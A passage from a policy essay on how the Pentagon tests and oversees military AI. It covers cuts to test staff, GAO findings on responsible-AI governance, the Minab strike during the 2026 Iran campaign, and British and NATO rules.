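The change has already started for contractors. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies that sell to the Pentagon, treats the strategy and two other memoranda of the same date as a single push for "wartime speed". A company that reads the guide will probably invest in delivering quickly, because the Pentagon has said it will measure speed. The strategy also directs the Pentagon to measure how new AI affects missions. If the Pentagon takes that seriously, it will need much of the evidence that testers would have asked for.

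### Fewer testers

The assurance half of this policy depends on having enough people to do the work. In May 2025, before either document was issued, Hegseth told the independent test office to drop functions the law didn't require and cut its civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the numbers.

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
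| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Teams for air, naval, land, and space and strategic weapons | 62 | 17 | 28 |
| Land team alone | 19 | 4 | 5 |

The office's list of programmes to oversee also shrank, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons besides the cuts. Even with the shorter list, each post in the four weapons teams now covers about six programmes instead of four. The figures leave out military staff, and the services carry out the tests that the office oversees, so halving its posts doesn't necessarily halve the amount of testing.

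The cuts do leave fewer people outside the services who can call a test inadequate. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They also feared that the services might use the "middle tier" purchasing route, meant for rapid prototyping and fielding, to avoid some operational tests. The staff's office had just lost half its posts when they raised these concerns, and they described a risk, not a weapon that had failed. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

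GAO's earlier report, from December 2025, gives the best reason to doubt that testing slows the Pentagon down. It found that 79 major programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. Programmes often blame delays on problems found in testing, but GAO describes testing as frequently just the "canary in the coal mine". It reveals that a programme began with unrealistic assumptions about cost or performance, which would remain if the test were abolished.

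GAO recommends involving testers while officials are still planning the purchase, testing repeatedly as the design changes, and collecting users' views throughout. It found that Pentagon policy largely included these practices for urgent and software purchases, but mostly left them out for the two purchasing routes that account for most of the spending. None of the eight programmes whose documents it examined had used them. Officials at the Air Force Test Center said that testers had traditionally not shared findings with a programme until the report was signed, so engineers kept building around faults that testers had already found. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

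Involving testers early therefore serves both sides of the argument about speed. But this requires more testers at the start of a programme, and in November 2025 Hegseth ordered the department to reduce test oversight.

### Whether anyone will watch after release

The Pentagon division that promotes "responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, is smaller still. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, counted 378 reported uses of AI across the Department of Defense. According to Military Times's account of the report, the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 actions in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished in April. A council meant to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter setting out its duties and meetings, although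 the 2022 plan had called for one.

GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects. NPR's account gives three results that matter for fielding:

- six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations;
- four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets;
- three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after release.

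The six who had found risks are the least worrying, because any system has risks and a team that reports none may not have looked. "Don't know" about monitoring is more serious, since much of the case for fielding early depends on somebody noticing faults in use. In a 2022 sheet, the CDAO included real-time monitoring and user feedback in the Pentagon's plan for earning the trust of troops. Still, ten projects can't represent 378. Even if GAO had drawn them at random, three in ten would be compatible with anything from 7 to 65 per cent of the whole. Some of the ten were also at an early stage, when an official may not know yet.

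The Pentagon agreed to write the charter and address the staffing. According to KJZZ, it had done neither by 22 October, and GAO considered the Pentagon unlikely to fill the vacancies. The tenets come from a memorandum, so projects can ignore them without breaking a binding instruction. Programme offices can also repeat earlier offices' mistakes, because Pentagon policy doesn't require anyone to collect lessons from buying AI, including lessons about what testing to demand. GAO found this gap in a separate review of 13 AI purchases by several agencies.

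In September, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that they feared agencies were putting adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance. Owen Daniels of CSET more persuasively told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same thing as AI that works in operations. An office that finds out which systems fail is useful even to a commander who has no interest in ethics.

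### What the Iran campaign can and can't show

The 2026 war with Iran is the largest known use of AI in American targeting, and people on both sides of the argument now cite it.

In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, confirmed that they were using AI tools to sift large amounts of data, and said that humans would always make the final decision about what to strike. American forces said they had hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The claim that the Maven Smart System, with Claude inside it, proposed and ranked targets comes from press reports and commentary. The reports don't establish how many of its proposals officers accepted, how long they looked at each, or how many were wrong.

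On 28 February, the first day, a missile hit a girls' primary school next to a Revolutionary Guards base in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported more than 150 deaths, most of them children. Critics soon suggested that AI had chosen the target, and members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether Maven had played any part. In March the New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found American forces responsible. Officers had apparently used outdated intelligence that showed the building as part of the base. Officials told the paper that human error was a more likely cause than new technology.

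That doesn't rule out a role for the AI, though no public evidence establishes one. Officials have an interest in protecting a system they are expanding, and a preliminary finding can change. But old records have led to such strikes without any AI. In 1999 an American bomber destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Planners had picked the wrong building, and the databases meant to catch the error didn't show the embassy's real address.

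Investigators would need the system's logs to attribute the Minab strike to AI. The logs might show that Maven proposed the school, that it ranked a target a person had entered, or that it wasn't used on this target at all. Investigators would also need to know whether the officers who approved the strike would have checked the building's current use if they had been handling fewer targets. AI could have contributed to the strike by adding to their workload, even if its output contained no errors, because it supplies targets faster than people can verify the records behind them. At 1,000 targets a day, a database that is wrong about one building in 200 produces five wrong strikes a day, even if the software reads it accurately.

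A programme office can act on that without waiting for the inquiry. It can plant outdated records in a test, such as one for a barracks that became a clinic three years ago, and count how often the system and its users detect them. It can also require every proposed target to carry the date when someone last confirmed what the building was.

The number of targets struck, like the earlier figures on Maven's speed and staffing, shows that the process was fast, but it isn't evidence that the system picked the right targets.

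### British and NATO rules

Britain has gone further than the United States in putting its expectations for AI into one binding rulebook. The Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It applies to defence AI from planning to disposal, including AI built into other systems. Teams must define each system's purpose, test it, and keep checking it in service. More serious ethical risks require approval from more senior people, and the most serious require approval from ministers. Each major defence organisation has a senior officer who is accountable for responsible AI.

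Those officers now report publicly. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the progress made since 2024 and how the ministry is turning policy into practice. In the same period, the American council with a similar job stopped meeting for months.

The British rules have been tested less. In January 2025 the House of Commons Defence Committee found a gap between the ministry's rhetoric about AI and what it was doing. Rules that cover a few modest systems may look better than rules that have to cover 378 uses of AI during a war. JSP 936 is also policy, not an Act of Parliament, so a government in a hurry could change it, as Washington changed its own policy. Its advantage is that any exception has to go to a named senior person, who is then responsible for the decision to hurry.

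In 2021, NATO members agreed on six principles for military AI, including reliability and "governability". Reliability means that an AI application should have a well-defined use and be tested and assured for that use throughout its life. Governability means that people should be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO has no release procedure of its own and relies mostly on its members to certify what they bring. This leaves a gap in a coalition headquarters, where a Danish officer may act on a target that an American system proposed from British data, even though each country has tested only its own part.

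NATO can also buy systems quickly. In 2025 it bought a version of the Maven Smart System for its operational command, and announced that the purchase had taken only six months from requirement to contract. That is long enough to run a serious trial with officers from several countries, if someone prepares it during contract negotiations. NATO published no error rates, so a member that sends officers to that headquarters should ask for the test report before they start work.
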